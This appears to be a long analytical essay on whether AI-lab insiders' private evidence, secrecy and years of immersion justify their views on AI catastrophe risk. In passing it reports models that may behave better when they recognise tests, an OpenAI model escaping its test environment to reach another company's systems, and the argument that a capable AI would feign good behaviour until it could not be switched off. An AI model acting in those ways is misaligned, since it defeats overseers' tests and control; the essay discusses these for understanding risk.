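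The web page that reports Hinton's estimate argues that this much disagreement about how a machine works is a sign of an immature field, and that it should worry people when companies are making the machines more powerful every year. The disagreement is indeed no reassurance. But in an immature field, practical experience has not yet taught people what to expect, which weakens the case for relying on Hinton's feel for the technology as much as the case for relying on LeCun's.

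The timing also weakens the idea that a feel for neural networks revealed the danger. Hinton and Bengio had decades of practice before they began warning publicly about extinction in 2023, soon after ChatGPT showed everyone what the technology could do. Their experience may have helped them see what the new systems meant, but LeCun had comparable experience, saw the same systems and was not alarmed.

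## What people inside frontier labs know

An engineer at a frontier lab has a feel for the technology, but she also sees systems that the public can't use, and test results and decisions that her company keeps to itself. This is private evidence in the strict sense, and the companies admit that it exists. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

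How much this evidence justifies insiders' confidence in their views depends on how long it stays private and whether it concerns catastrophe or only the speed of progress. The estimates below are rough and based mostly on cases from 2026.

| What insiders can see | How long it stays private | What it mainly concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased models | Two to four months | Speed |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Months, and some details perhaps for years | Speed |
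| Training methods | A year or more | Speed |
| Results of safety tests | Weeks to months | Danger |
| How the company makes safety decisions | Often until somebody resigns | Danger |

### Models the public cannot use

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Some OpenAI employees must have known beforehand what the model could do, but most mathematicians found out that day.

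On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published scores that let outsiders compare the company's public and unreleased models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, lists the scores, which come from an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Three unreleased models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, and Anthropic's staff already use the last one.

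The newest model is 6.9 points ahead of any model Anthropic sells. The unreleased models improved by about 3.5 points a month between August and November, and the public ones by about 1.9 points a month between June and November. At those rates, the lead equals two to four months of progress.

A few months can matter a great deal to a forecaster. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, scored about 8 points higher on the index than a model released two months earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on a forecasting blog, estimates that a gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Its author had recently written about the future pace of AI and "completely failed to anticipate this". Anyone who had seen the model's results in March could have made a better forecast.

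But a lead of a few months cannot explain a disagreement that has lasted for years. Companies have since released or surpassed nearly every model that insiders were testing in 2023, yet the two camps are still far apart. LeCun was still unworried when he gave his talk in Seoul, six days after OpenAI posted its mathematics.

### How fast the work is going

Insiders can also see how much AI is helping to build the next AI. Many people worried about AI catastrophe fear that each AI will speed up the building of the next until nobody can control the process. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that public tests can't show how much AI is helping and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity,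 because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Outsiders who learned the figure disagreed about what it meant. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, modelled what it implies for research, and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion. The figure is hard to interpret partly because engineers do more than write code. If half of their time goes on other work, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work, then even instant coding could only double their output.

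Another internal figure caused a sharper disagreement, in which an outsider drew a more alarming conclusion than Anthropic did. Anthropic estimated that the productivity gain it observed would have to be about ten times larger to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the gain was really fourfold, but guesses that a fivefold speedup in researchers' work would be enough to double the pace.

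METR has seen much more than these published figures. Anthropic showed it confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about it after reading it.

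Outsiders have more trouble learning about training methods, and have sometimes guessed badly. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. Anthropic corrected one such estimate in early 2025, when it told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-calculation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

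The error matters for regulation because California and New York both use 10²⁶ calculations as a threshold in their AI safety laws. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without crossing it. That is a reason to worry about whether the laws will work, but it is little evidence of whether a model beyond the threshold would try to harm anyone.

The speed of AI progress affects the risk of catastrophe, since faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's poll, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If an engineer accepted both figures and was sure that progress would be slow, until something inside her lab convinced her that it would be rapid, her estimate of the odds of catastrophe would rise by a factor of about 5.4. The two groups in the adversarial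 collaboration gave odds that differed by a factor of about 208, so even this complete change of mind would leave a factor of nearly 40 unexplained.

### Aschenbrenner's few hundred people

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), published soon after he left OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was about to happen. He expected AI to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. He thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade.

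His first forecast has held up well. A model that makes progress on hundreds of open mathematical problems has outpaced nearly all graduates, at least in mathematics. The second forecast has another year to run. He may have been less accurate about what would drive the progress. He expected the largest training runs to use at least 100 times as much computing power as GPT-4's by the end of 2027. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so he expected at least 2 × 10²⁷ or so. Most of this year's Claude models used less than a twentieth of that. Better algorithms, which he also expected, seem to account for more of the progress.

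Aschenbrenner deserves credit for this, but it is weak support for the idea that insiders hold private evidence. He said his essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. If so, the few hundred people he wrote about had mostly understood things that anyone could have read. Other insiders have done worse. The writer Cal Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Nobody has scored a full set of insiders' predictions, so it is hard to know which of the two was more typical.

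Insiders who were right about the speed of AI progress still disagreed about the danger. Aschenbrenner was optimistic in 2024 that researchers could solve the technical problem of controlling superhuman AI. Two years later, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for solving it and is "not clearly on track to".

### Safety tests and safety decisions

Some inside information bears directly on danger. According to 机器之心's report of Kaplan's statement, Anthropic gave four models an automated test for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. Lower scores are better. The smallest model scored 3.19, the next two scored 3.10 and 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the most capable, scored 2.67. A sceptic could take this as a sign that smarter models are easier to align.

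However, Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. The model may be better behaved in general, or it may only behave better when it recognizes a test. Coxon told Axios that models' awareness of tests is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" (*Scoop*, 2026). Employees can see this awareness in their work without knowing which explanation is right.

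Companies seem more willing to share evidence about this kind of danger than about speed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would operate outside their developers' control. Apart from a few exceptions marked in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions. This makes commercial sense, because a competitor gains much more from a training method than from a description of an agent's bad behaviour.

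Outsiders usually learn how a company makes safety decisions only when someone leaves or talks to a journalist. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. The team got only 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote at the time that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in The Next Web).

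David Robinson was especially well placed to observe these decisions. He wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he called the company's culture broken. He argued that OpenAI's method of looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures.

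Testimony like Robinson's should matter more to sceptics than another impressive model. LeCun expects AI to be safer than jet aircraft if developers follow proper safety standards, and Robinson complains that one of the leading developers doesn't follow them. A sceptic who replies that the failures so far have been small enough to fix is relying on companies to keep catching them in time, and Robinson knows more about that than the sceptic does.

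### Whether insiders agree

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger confirmed this in the post where he gave his estimate of more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that ignoring such people would be reckless, since they have seen models that the public has not.

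Coxon's own account suggests that the agreement is narrower than this. He did research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Employees of both companies work with models near the frontier. If access were what made people afraid, OpenAI's staff should be about as frightened as Anthropic's. LeCun also had inside access for years, as chief AI scientist at Meta, and came away with no concerns about extinction. (He has not seen what Anthropic and OpenAI have built since, so he is an imperfect comparison.)

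Insiders who share the same fear disagree about what to do. Coxon thinks neither company is acting responsibly, although he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and says the company is trying its best. Executives at both companies argue that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time.

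In an open letter published by the news site Transformer on 8 October, Bengio (2026) asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He accepted that employees have far more information than the public and that this is a real reason to stay. He rejected the companies' argument that they must keep racing because their rivals would be less careful. By his account, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just given speeches to the UN Security Council much like his own. Anthropic moved a little in his direction in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Bengio and the two executives seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether a company can reduce it by staying in the race.

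No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of lab staff for their probability of catastrophe, so it is hard to say what the typical employee thinks. The July statement calling for ways to slow AI development had gathered more than 1,300 signatures from frontier labs by September, but only people who agree with a petition sign it. Anthropic did survey some employees about how they use its models, and relied on the results in a report on the risks of automated research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was small and partly because of how Anthropic framed the questions.

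People outside the labs also give estimates similar to Hubinger's. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's 10% covers only the next decade, so he is more worried than they were, but not vastly more.

Hubinger's concern also predates this year's models. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that Hubinger, his former manager, has worked on these problems for almost a decade. Benton offers this as proof of Hubinger's sincerity, and it is good proof. But it also makes Hubinger's estimate less informative about what he has seen inside Anthropic, because he was worried before he could see it. An employee who joined as a sceptic and became alarmed would provide better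 evidence of what the private evidence shows.

### Who joins, who leaves and who holds shares

Anthropic presents itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so it probably attracts people who already think AI is dangerous. That could explain why its staff are more worried than OpenAI's. It could also explain Marks's remark about seniority, if the senior employees joined early, when most people who chose the company would have had such worries already. Marks may still be right that senior staff know more, but his observation fits both explanations.

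Resignations can mislead outsiders about how worried a lab's researchers are. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and half are seriously worried. If 25 of the worried ones resign, only a third of those who remain are worried, while every former employee who speaks to a journalist is, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left by August 2024. He suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to building such a system and not ready for it.

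Money could push opinions in either direction. Critics say the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. But an employee with valuable shares also has a reason to believe her work is safe. Bengio admits that a similar motive, though not a financial one, led him to play down his colleagues' warnings for years. He could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

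Coxon is an unusually good witness on this point because he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he was very unlikely to be trying to raise the company's valuation. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised. Giving up his Anthropic shares is evidence that he believes what he says, though he could still be wrong.

People who leave have interests too. Bengio now runs LawZero, a non-profit that develops AI designed to be safe. In his letter he announced more than $200 million of government money for it and invited lab researchers to join efforts like his. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that stood to profit if he was right about AI. These interests don't show that either man is mistaken, and an outsider who discounted everyone with something to gain would have few experts to consult.

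A better test would be to give the same access to people who start out on different sides. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. The choice of evaluators will matter, because METR, the obvious candidate, also recruits people who are worried about AI risk. Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to join it. If some of the evaluators were sceptics, and all of them recorded their probability of catastrophe before and after their time inside, the public could learn how much the inside evidence changes people's estimates without seeing the evidence itself.

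## Reasons withheld because of secrecy or danger

Some people could explain their reasons for their views about AI, but they keep quiet because speaking would do harm, help a competitor or break a contract. Their decision to keep quiet may itself reveal something, whereas a listener can't conclude much from the silence of an engineer who is willing to explain a hunch but can't put it into words.

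### Knowledge that could do harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) sorted the risks of spreading true information into types. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, because someone could use it directly. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. A capable physicist who heard of using nuclear fission in a bomb could work out much of the rest, and proof that such a bomb was possible would encourage others to try. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. An attacker has many options to search through, and may learn from a warning where to look first.

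A researcher who has thought of a plausible way to kill millions of people with AI has a legitimate reason to keep it to herself. If a sceptic asks her exactly how AI would cause a catastrophe, a full answer may include details she shouldn't publish.

But this excuse applies to less of the dispute than it seems to. The argument that a capable machine would resist being switched off is not dangerous to share, and people have debated it openly for years. Someone who expects catastrophe because machines will escape human control can therefore publish most of her case. Instructions for making a pathogen with a model's help are dangerous, but even then she can often publish a test score without the method. Bostrom does not try to weigh these hazards against the benefits of openness, so we can't tell from his categories whether any particular secret is worth keeping.

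The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on preventing AI catastrophe, applied similar reasoning to its own research. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that it would keep most new results private unless staff explicitly decided to release them. He feared that learning how to make AI safe might also show people how to make it more powerful. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors in a computer's sums, could never have had that effect, because it doesn't make the sums faster. But probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, though nobody could have guessed this from the theory alone. Soares thought it was very hard to tell early on which sort of insight a researcher had, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

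Some of Soares's reasons for secrecy had little to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and MIRI's researchers reported that they thought more freely in private. Soares accepted that secrecy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems. He also said he was conveying "what I believe, but not necessarily why", so readers had to take part of the case for secrecy on trust as well.

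### Trade secrets and leaving terms

Bostrom points out that many firms depend on knowing things their competitors don't, and that they use non-disclosure agreements to protect that knowledge. An AI company therefore has a commercial motive to hide a training method whether or not the method is dangerous. An employee's contract may cover both commercial secrets and evidence of danger, so outsiders can't tell which she is withholding.

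Until 2024, OpenAI went further, asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and threatening their vested shares if they refused. The news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024 and reported that they also forbade people to mention that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press coverage.

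Ordinary confidentiality agreements cover facts that a company wants to keep secret, but OpenAI's non-disparagement terms covered opinions, so a former employee who had signed could not safely tell the public that she found the published evidence alarming. The terms also made other former employees' silence hard to interpret, because outsiders could not tell whether someone had no complaints or was barred from voicing them.

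In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, since those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks they feared. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

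- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested shares
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

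The signatories were not asking for an end to secrecy. Under their proposals, publishing a confidential result would be a last resort.

### What silence reveals

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence can be very informative. They considered sellers who know how good their product is and can't lie about it, but may stay silent.

Suppose each AI company has a safety score for its model, with every score from 0 to 100 equally common. Each company wants to look safe, and can either publish its true score or say nothing. If they all said nothing, the public would assume an average score of 50, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing. The public would then assume that the silent companies averaged 25, so those between 25 and 50 would gain by publishing too. This continues until only a company that scored 0 has nothing to gain, so the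 public should treat any silent company as if it had scored 0.

Silence from a company that wants to look safe is a sign of danger. The same logic applies to people who want to raise the alarm. If a concerned researcher says she has compelling evidence and is free to publish it but doesn't, her listeners should suspect that it is not very compelling and doubt her case.

All this changes if some people really can't disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that managers can hide bad news when investors know that some managers have no news to give. A secrecy agreement has the same effect if outsiders can't see who is bound by one. Suppose a quarter of the AI companies can't publish their scores, for reasons unrelated to the scores. The other companies will publish if they score above 33 and stay silent if they score below it. Half of the silent companies are then bound and average 50, and the other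 half are hiding and average about 17. The public should assume a silent company scores 33 instead of 0, so a company scoring below 33 prefers to stay silent.

Because some people really are bound to secrecy, others who merely have something to hide can claim to be, so a listener needs to find out whether a particular speaker is bound. The speaker can often prove it by showing her contract without revealing the information it protects. OpenAI's old terms ruled this out because the contract itself was secret.

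### What a hint is worth

People with secrets usually hint at what they know. They say that their listeners would be more worried if they heard the full explanation, or less worried if they saw the internal tests. A listener can treat such a hint like any other report and ask how often people give it when they have no evidence for it.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 insiders, 100 hold strong secret evidence of danger, and 80 of them hint at it. Of the other 900, 180 also hint, because they are anxious, want to seem important or have overrated weak evidence. Only 80 of the 260 hints are well founded, so a hint raises the chance that the speaker has strong evidence from 10% to about 31%. This result depends heavily on the invented numbers.

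| Holders of strong evidence who hint | Others who hint | Chance that a hint is well founded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 40% | 20% | 18% |
| 80% | 60% | 13% |
| 80% | 2% | 82% |

The second row shows what happens if the people with the best evidence are also the most careful. Even a hint can be an attention hazard, since an adversary who learns that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Someone who took this danger seriously might not hint at all, so more of the hints would come from people with weaker evidence.

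In the third row, insiders hint out of habit, and a hint gives a listener almost no evidence. In the last row, a speaker who gives a false hint would suffer for it, for example by losing her job or her reputation once the truth came out. A listener should therefore give more weight to a hint from someone who will suffer if it turns out to be false.

The 31% is the chance that someone has strong evidence, not the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the evidence would justify a 20% probability of catastrophe, and that without it the right figure is 1%. Before the hint, a listener already knew that one insider in ten held such evidence, so she should have put the probability at 2.9%. The hint should raise it to about 7%, well below the 20% that the speaker may rightly hold.

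### Arguments that outsiders cannot check

Secrecy also keeps unfriendly experts from finding mistakes. Only colleagues can check a secret argument, and they may have accepted its assumptions before they took the job. MIRI considered it an advantage that its researchers would not feel "pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences". Justifying intuitions this way is slow and often unpleasant, but it is one of the main ways people discover that an intuition is wrong.

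Two years later, Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the undisclosed research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. Outside experts might have helped answer the last question, perhaps years earlier, if they had seen the research. But Soares had said in 2018 that people who read MIRI's published papers often misunderstood them deeply, so publishing the research might have achieved little.

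The failure matters to the wider dispute because MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about other groups' approaches too. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. It has published many arguments for that view that sceptics can read, but some of its pessimism may come from years of unsuccessful work that outsiders can't inspect. The failure of that work suggests that the problem is very hard if the work was well designed, but is much weaker evidence if the theory behind it was poor, and outsiders have no good way to tell which is true. MIRI has since made policy and public communication its priority, and now describes candour as a good default.

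Some sound warnings are too dangerous to spell out, so secrecy does not show that an argument is probably bad. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it uses up. He realised that this could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. If anyone had insisted then that such a bomb was impossible, Rotblat could not have corrected them without spreading the idea.

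Rotblat was right to stand by his view because he could check the physics himself. But a colleague who heard only that he knew something alarming would have had much less reason to change her mind.

### One person's judgement about what is safe to say

When the war began, Rotblat feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he changed his mind and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. Other physicists had probably noticed the same thing about uranium, and any of them could have revealed it.

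Bostrom and colleagues call the problem in such cases the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people know of a finding that would do more harm than good if it came out. They all want what is best, but each estimates the value of publishing with some random error. If each has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the probability that at least one of N people does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

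If errors follow a bell curve and the harm from publishing is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. A group of four then has a 50% chance of letting the secret out, and a group of ten has a chance of more than 80%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the person who most overestimates the value of publishing decides for everyone.

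The bias runs the other way when anyone can block publication. If a lab releases a test result only after its lawyers, security staff and safety team have all agreed, the most fearful of them decides, and the lab will tend to keep too much secret. So an employee who is sure that a document must be made public has reason to distrust their own judgement, and so does a manager who is sure that it must stay secret.

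The curse also distorts what outsiders hear, much as resignations do. If twenty people at a lab have seen the same worrying result, the one who goes public is probably among those who find it most worrying.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The people concerned can share their reasoning, although that doesn't help when sharing it is dangerous. They can demand a bigger apparent benefit before acting alone. In one version of the model, each of four people should publish only if the benefit seems to exceed one standard deviation, whereas a sole decision-maker needs only to expect some benefit. Or they can follow what a majority of the group would decide, while keeping their own opinion of whether the majority is right.

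Daniel Ellsberg's case makes this last suggestion look doubtful. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers released. That works better in hindsight than in advance, because outsiders cannot sensibly vote on a document they haven't read. The model also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good, but colleagues at an AI company who own shares in it may have financial reasons to vote for silence.

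### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger laws, the act covers warnings of danger only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A warning about human extinction would meet that threshold, but the limits on who can report and to whom may still be an obstacle, since the law does not give employees a right to tell the public.

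The EU AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, with protection due to start in August 2026. The directive sometimes protects people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on a report. But it gives less protection to an employee who thinks a fully legal model is dangerous. She would have a stronger case if the company had neglected its duty under the Act to assess and reduce the risks of its most capable models.

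The United States has no equivalent federal law. A bill before Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the need for it with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told the government.

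Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. When Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026, Congress had not passed any of these proposals.

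Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support Grassley's bill but find several gaps in it. An employee who reports a danger must also show that the company failed to respond appropriately, which lets an employer defend itself by pointing to any response. The bill covers contractors, but may leave out researchers at independent organisations who test a company's models without being paid by it. It also does not protect someone who tells the public, even after official channels have failed or when the danger is imminent.

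Better protection for whistleblowers would also make insiders' silence more informative, because fewer of them could say that they were bound to secrecy. If any employee could safely take secret evidence to a regulator, one who told journalists that she knew something terrible would need to explain why she had never reported it.

### Showing the evidence to someone else

Some secrets can be shared with a few trusted people without being made public. Suppose trusted reviewers confirm 90% of strong cases and mistakenly confirm 10% of weak ones. If one of them reads the evidence behind a hint and confirms it, the odds that the evidence is strong rise ninefold, which raises a listener's probability that it is strong from 31% to 80%. Few other remedies could raise confidence so much without publishing anything. Scientific journals have used a similar process since the early 2000s, when several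 agreed to screen papers that might help people make biological weapons and to take outside advice on them. Obernolte's draft has a section on independent audits of AI developers.

The calculation depends on the listener trusting the reviewer, so each side should name a reviewer. Evaluators working inside the labs should include sceptics for the same reason.

Readers have to take less on trust when a prediction is sealed and opened later. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters, and two years later he unscrambled them to prove that he had already known it. A researcher today can publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. The code doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the document can use it to confirm that the text hasn't changed. A lab employee could seal a forecast based on confidential tests this way and open it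 once the model was public.

This proves when she made the forecast, but not that she had good reasons for it. She could also cheat by sealing several forecasts and opening only the successful one. Someone who predicts five yes-or-no events needs only 32 sealed documents to guarantee that one is completely right. A third party should therefore record how many documents she has sealed, and she should agree to open them all.

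Unlike reviewers or sealed documents, regulators can act on a secret without first convincing the public. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and exempts these summaries from public records requests. From 2027 the state's attorney general must also publish an annual report with anonymised information about employees' disclosures. The reports could give outsiders a first idea of how often insiders raise such alarms through official channels, but probably not of how often the alarms are justified. Someone competent would have to read and judge the evidence to determine that, which METR found hard to do at Anthropic.

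## Long immersion in the arguments

Most of the case for expecting an AI catastrophe is public, in books, papers and blog posts that any sceptic could read, so secrecy can't explain why so many able people reject it. People who expect a catastrophe often say that the case takes years to understand and that few sceptics have spent that long on it. If so, their understanding comes close to private evidence, because hardly anyone will spend years having it explained to them. Critics reply that people who spend years among believers can also become very sure of something false.

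### What the years are supposed to teach

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) describes setting aside a few weeks to work out what he thought about the danger. This proved much harder than he expected, and after several months of reading, thinking and talking to people, he offered only "a few observations".

The debate over the off switch shows why learning the arguments can take so long. Newcomers often object that people could turn a dangerous machine off. The usual reply is that a very capable machine would foresee this and behave well until nobody could stop it. A newcomer may then suggest testing machines for this kind of deception, and learn that current models can often distinguish tests from real use. If she suggests using other AIs as guards, the reply is that the guards might have the same fault. Sceptics have answers to several of these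 replies, and people have written a good deal about each. Someone who stops after the first exchange has rejected a much simpler argument than the one made by people who worry about AI catastrophe.

Newcomers may also lack the concepts needed to follow the arguments. When they hear that an AI would "want" to survive, they may think this means it would have feelings or an instinct for self-preservation. The argument is only that surviving would help the AI reach its goal, and it takes some practice to keep the two ideas apart.

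Someone who studies arguments gets none of the prompt feedback that an engineer gets from experiments, and mostly learns whether other people agree with her. Long study does not reliably produce agreement either. In *Hashing out long standing disagreements seems low value*, a MIRI researcher describes hundreds of hours of effort that brought the researcher's views only a little closer to those of Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher. Where the two still contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong despite all that study.

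### Who stays in the field

The best-known doubts about immersion come from Sempere (2023), who had been through it. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he explained why estimates such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070 made him uneasy. He had absorbed such views in the circles around MIRI between 2016 and 2019, and was partly arguing against his earlier beliefs. He still put the chance of doom at around 10%, so most sceptics would consider him worried about AI risk.

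Besides distrusting long chains of reasoning, Sempere worried mainly about which arguments people find and pass on. A small, clever community had spent years producing arguments for the danger, and no community had spent as long looking for arguments against it. Suppose there are 50 equally strong considerations on each side, and people worried about AI have found 40 of theirs while sceptics have found 10. A newcomer who reads all the arguments found so far will think the evidence heavily favours the worried side, although the full set of considerations is evenly balanced.

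Members of Sempere's forecasting team compared this to Christian apologetics. Apologists have an answer to every common objection, partly because people who find the religion implausible seldom make a career of refuting it. Similarly, someone whose first reaction is that AI risk is nonsense will probably work on something else. One forecaster pointed out that defenders of evolution also had a ready answer to every creationist, so the pattern doesn't show that a view is false, though it does make winning arguments against newcomers weak evidence that the view is true.

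A simple model shows how much selection alone can affect opinion within a field. In the model, 1,000 people meet an argument, and slightly more of them find it persuasive if it is sound than if it is not. Of those it persuades, 80% stay in the field, compared with 5% of the rest.

| | If the argument is sound | If it is unsound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People it persuades | 120 | 100 |
| Persuaded people who stay | 96 | 80 |
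| Unpersuaded people who stay | 44 | 45 |
| Believers as a share of those who stay | 69% | 64% |

The fact that about two thirds of the field believe the argument gives an outsider almost no evidence about whether it is sound. If the outsider hears that one randomly chosen member believes it, the odds that it is sound should rise by a factor of only 1.07. The share of believers depends far more on how many doubters stay in the field than on whether the argument is sound. With 20% of doubters staying instead of 5%, believers would make up 35% of the field if the argument were sound and 31% if it were not.

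Nobody in this model is biased or dishonest, but in real life social pressure and financial incentives add to the effect. Sempere noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates of the risk, which he took as a sign of social pressure, though some of them may have learned something from being closer to the people building the systems. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, in *Why smart people make weak arguments*, think that AI company leaders who make grand predictions are probably not lying and have "simply drunk their own Kool-Aid". A researcher whose job is to prevent a catastrophe has a similar incentive to keep believing that one is likely.

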